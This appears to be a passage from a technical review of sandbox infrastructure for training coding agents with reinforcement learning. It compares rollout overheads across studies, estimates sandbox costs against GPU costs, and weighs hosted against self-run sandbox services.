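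A second experiment measured what the model learned, using six pairs of 150-step runs. The team chose its analysis method before starting. One run in each pair used the original grading, and the other combined a preflight check of the tasks, a small pool of reused grading sandboxes, and access tokens for those sandboxes. The team tested each model on 112 tasks not used in its training, with eight attempts per task. The models trained with the changes solved 46.1% on average, 2.33 percentage points less than the 48.4% for those trained with the original grading. They did worse in five pairs and equally well in one.

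The statistical evidence for a real decline is borderline. The 95% interval for the difference, −4.22 to −0.43 points, excludes zero, but a second test, based only on how often chance would produce differences this one-sided, gives *p* = 0.0625. One pair tied, and the other five differences all went the same way. If the changes had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all five agreeing would be 2 ÷ 2⁵, or 0.0625. This is the smallest value the test can give with five differences.

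The experiment gives no reason to expect that the package improves learning. It also can't show which part, if any, did harm, because it changed several things at once. The preflight check removed three training tasks, which had supplied 2.5% of the graded attempts in the original runs, so the two versions trained on different data. The undersized pool also delayed many gradings, which could have changed which rollouts finished in time for each update. The delays can't have lowered the scores by cutting training short, because both versions completed 150 steps.

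### Studies that find larger overheads

In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran fixed sequences of commands 100 times on each of four systems: single containers, a hosted sandbox service, containers under Kubernetes, and cloud virtual machines. Start-up times for a minimal command differed by a factor of up to 110, but the gap between the hosted sandbox and the virtual machine fell to a factor of about 1.9 when the task included cloning a repository, applying a patch and running tests.

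For a sequence of 150 actions, the fastest system took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5. Over a million rollouts, the 19.1-second difference adds up to about 5,300 hours of worker time. At the list prices Yan and colleagues used, an Amazon sandbox with two virtual cores and 8 gibibytes of memory costs 10 to 20 cents an hour, so those hours cost roughly $500 to $1,050. By comparison, Amazon's campaigns used about 17,000 GPU-hours per million rollout sandboxes, worth around $350,000.

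The delay is more expensive if GPUs wait for it. Even then, 19.1 seconds is only about 2% of the average rollout time of 920 seconds that Du and colleagues measured. Graviet and colleagues left out model generation and reward computation and did not train a model, so they couldn't measure how much of the delay would reach the learner. They acknowledge that their projections aren't universal cost estimates. All five work at Daytona, a company that sells hosted sandboxes, and the hosted sandbox started fastest in their tests. Daytona makes the same argument on its website, where it calculates that 100 milliseconds per action adds up to 14 hours over 500,000 actions. The arithmetic is right, but adding up a small delay across the whole fleet makes it look large.

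The *NitroBox* training result is harder to dismiss because it measures a complete run, which took about 12 hours less than with Docker. If the whole saving came from creating, resetting and deleting sandboxes faster, those operations must have taken about 13 hours, or a third, of the Docker run. Amazon's figures for these operations are far lower, possibly because its sandboxes last for a whole rollout, while NitroBox helps most where containers are constantly reset. NitroBox's developers also chose their own comparison, as Amazon's team did for Sandman, and a better-tuned Docker installation might have narrowed the gap.

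*RollArt* reports results between these extremes. In a 366-second training step on 32 GPUs, starting the environments took 15% of the time, model generation 54% and the update 23%. When environments failed to start properly, steps averaged 513 seconds, and start-up took 78% of the rollout time. Such failures occurred in about one in ten steps of a large production run at Alibaba. After the team added caches for the container images, more than 99.99% of environments started successfully, nearly all within a minute. Much of the overhead therefore came from a fault the team could fix, which they would have missed by measuring only successful steps.

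According to verl's documentation, a remote sandbox service can cut reward-stage time by 10% to 30%, depending on the quality of the generated code. The documentation doesn't describe an experiment, and the figure covers only the reward stage. Cutting test time by 30% shortens a whole training step by 2.4% if tests take up 8% of the step, and by about 11% if they take up 38%. The gain presumably comes from extra processor cores, since SandboxFusion was slower than verl's own runner when each had one machine.

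The service may have even less effect when programs are short. Microsoft measured 0.3 seconds per call for rStar2-Agent, and at that speed three tool calls add about one second to a rollout.

### What the sandboxes cost

Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost between 1.7% and 4.0% as much as the GPUs in three of their campaigns. The calculation uses Amazon's list prices of $160.65 an hour for eight B200 GPUs and $4.75 an hour for a machine with 96 virtual cores and 192 gibibytes of memory:

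- One GPU costs about $20.08 an hour.
- A sandbox costs $0.099 an hour by its share of the cores (2 of 96), or $0.198 by its share of the memory (8 of 192).
- The campaigns used 3.30 to 3.75 sandbox-hours per GPU-hour, which gives 1.6% to 3.7%.
- Repeated tests and evaluations add a little more.

This counts only the hours when sandboxes existed. A laboratory that keeps CPU machines ready for bursts also pays for them between bursts. At the same price, the 378 CPU machines in Amazon's cluster would cost about $600,000 for two weeks, more than the roughly $430,000 for the GPUs in all four campaigns. Amazon could spread this cost over other workloads, but a laboratory with a dedicated cluster might not be able to.

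By the same estimate, prewarming would add a cost equal to roughly 2.5% to 6% of the GPU cost, because it reserves 2.46 times as much processor time. Training would have to become faster by about that much to offset the added cost, and the paired runs were too noisy to show whether it did.

GPU time lost to failures can cost as much as the sandboxes. The team calculated upper limits on this loss for ten incidents. The incidents within the four campaigns wasted at most 324 to 473 GPU-hours, or 1.5% to 2.2% of the total. Outside the campaigns, one overload of the shared admission service wasted up to 1,145 GPU-hours, worth about $23,000.

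### Hosted or self-run

Amazon's team outgrew AgentCore Code Interpreter, a hosted service from Amazon Web Services. At the time, it offered only one sandbox size and did not support the custom images that software tasks need. By default, an account could run 1,000 sessions at once, but one later campaign needed up to 1,728 simultaneous rollouts.

The default limit of 30 calls per second applied to starting sessions, running commands and stopping sessions. If 1,728 rollouts each ran a command every 15 seconds, they would make about 115 calls per second. The team obtained higher limits for starting sessions and running commands, but bursts of stop calls still made rollouts time out. A laboratory considering a hosted service should therefore check the limit for every type of call, including cleanup calls.

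These limits applied to one product at one time, and Yan and colleagues did not test other hosted services. Hosted sandboxes can support large training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 256 H100 GPUs with sandboxes from Modal. Each rollout could have up to 72 turns, and a run of 4,000 steps took about 16 hours.

The network connection to a separate service can add little delay. In RollArt's experiments, data transfer between the model and its environments added 0.02 seconds per call on average and 1.4 seconds at most. The experiments ran on clusters belonging to one company, so a laboratory should measure the delay to its own provider.

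The main argument for a hosted service is that it saves engineers' time. E2B, which sells hosted sandboxes, says its customer Paper Instruments decided against building its own system because that would have taken engineers away from work on models and data. This is marketing, but Amazon's experience supports the point. Yan and colleagues list 41 operational problems, from expired images to machines that restarted under running jobs.

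At list prices, the sandboxes in Amazon's two weeks of campaigns cost about $7,000 to $17,000. If a hosted service charged twice as much, a year of continuous training at that scale would cost about $190,000 to $450,000 more, roughly the pay of one or two engineers. A smaller laboratory would save much less by running its own service and would need nearly as much expertise, so it should normally rent. Building a service makes sense for a laboratory that already operates a large cluster, needs more sandboxes than a provider will guarantee, or can't send its code and tests to another company.
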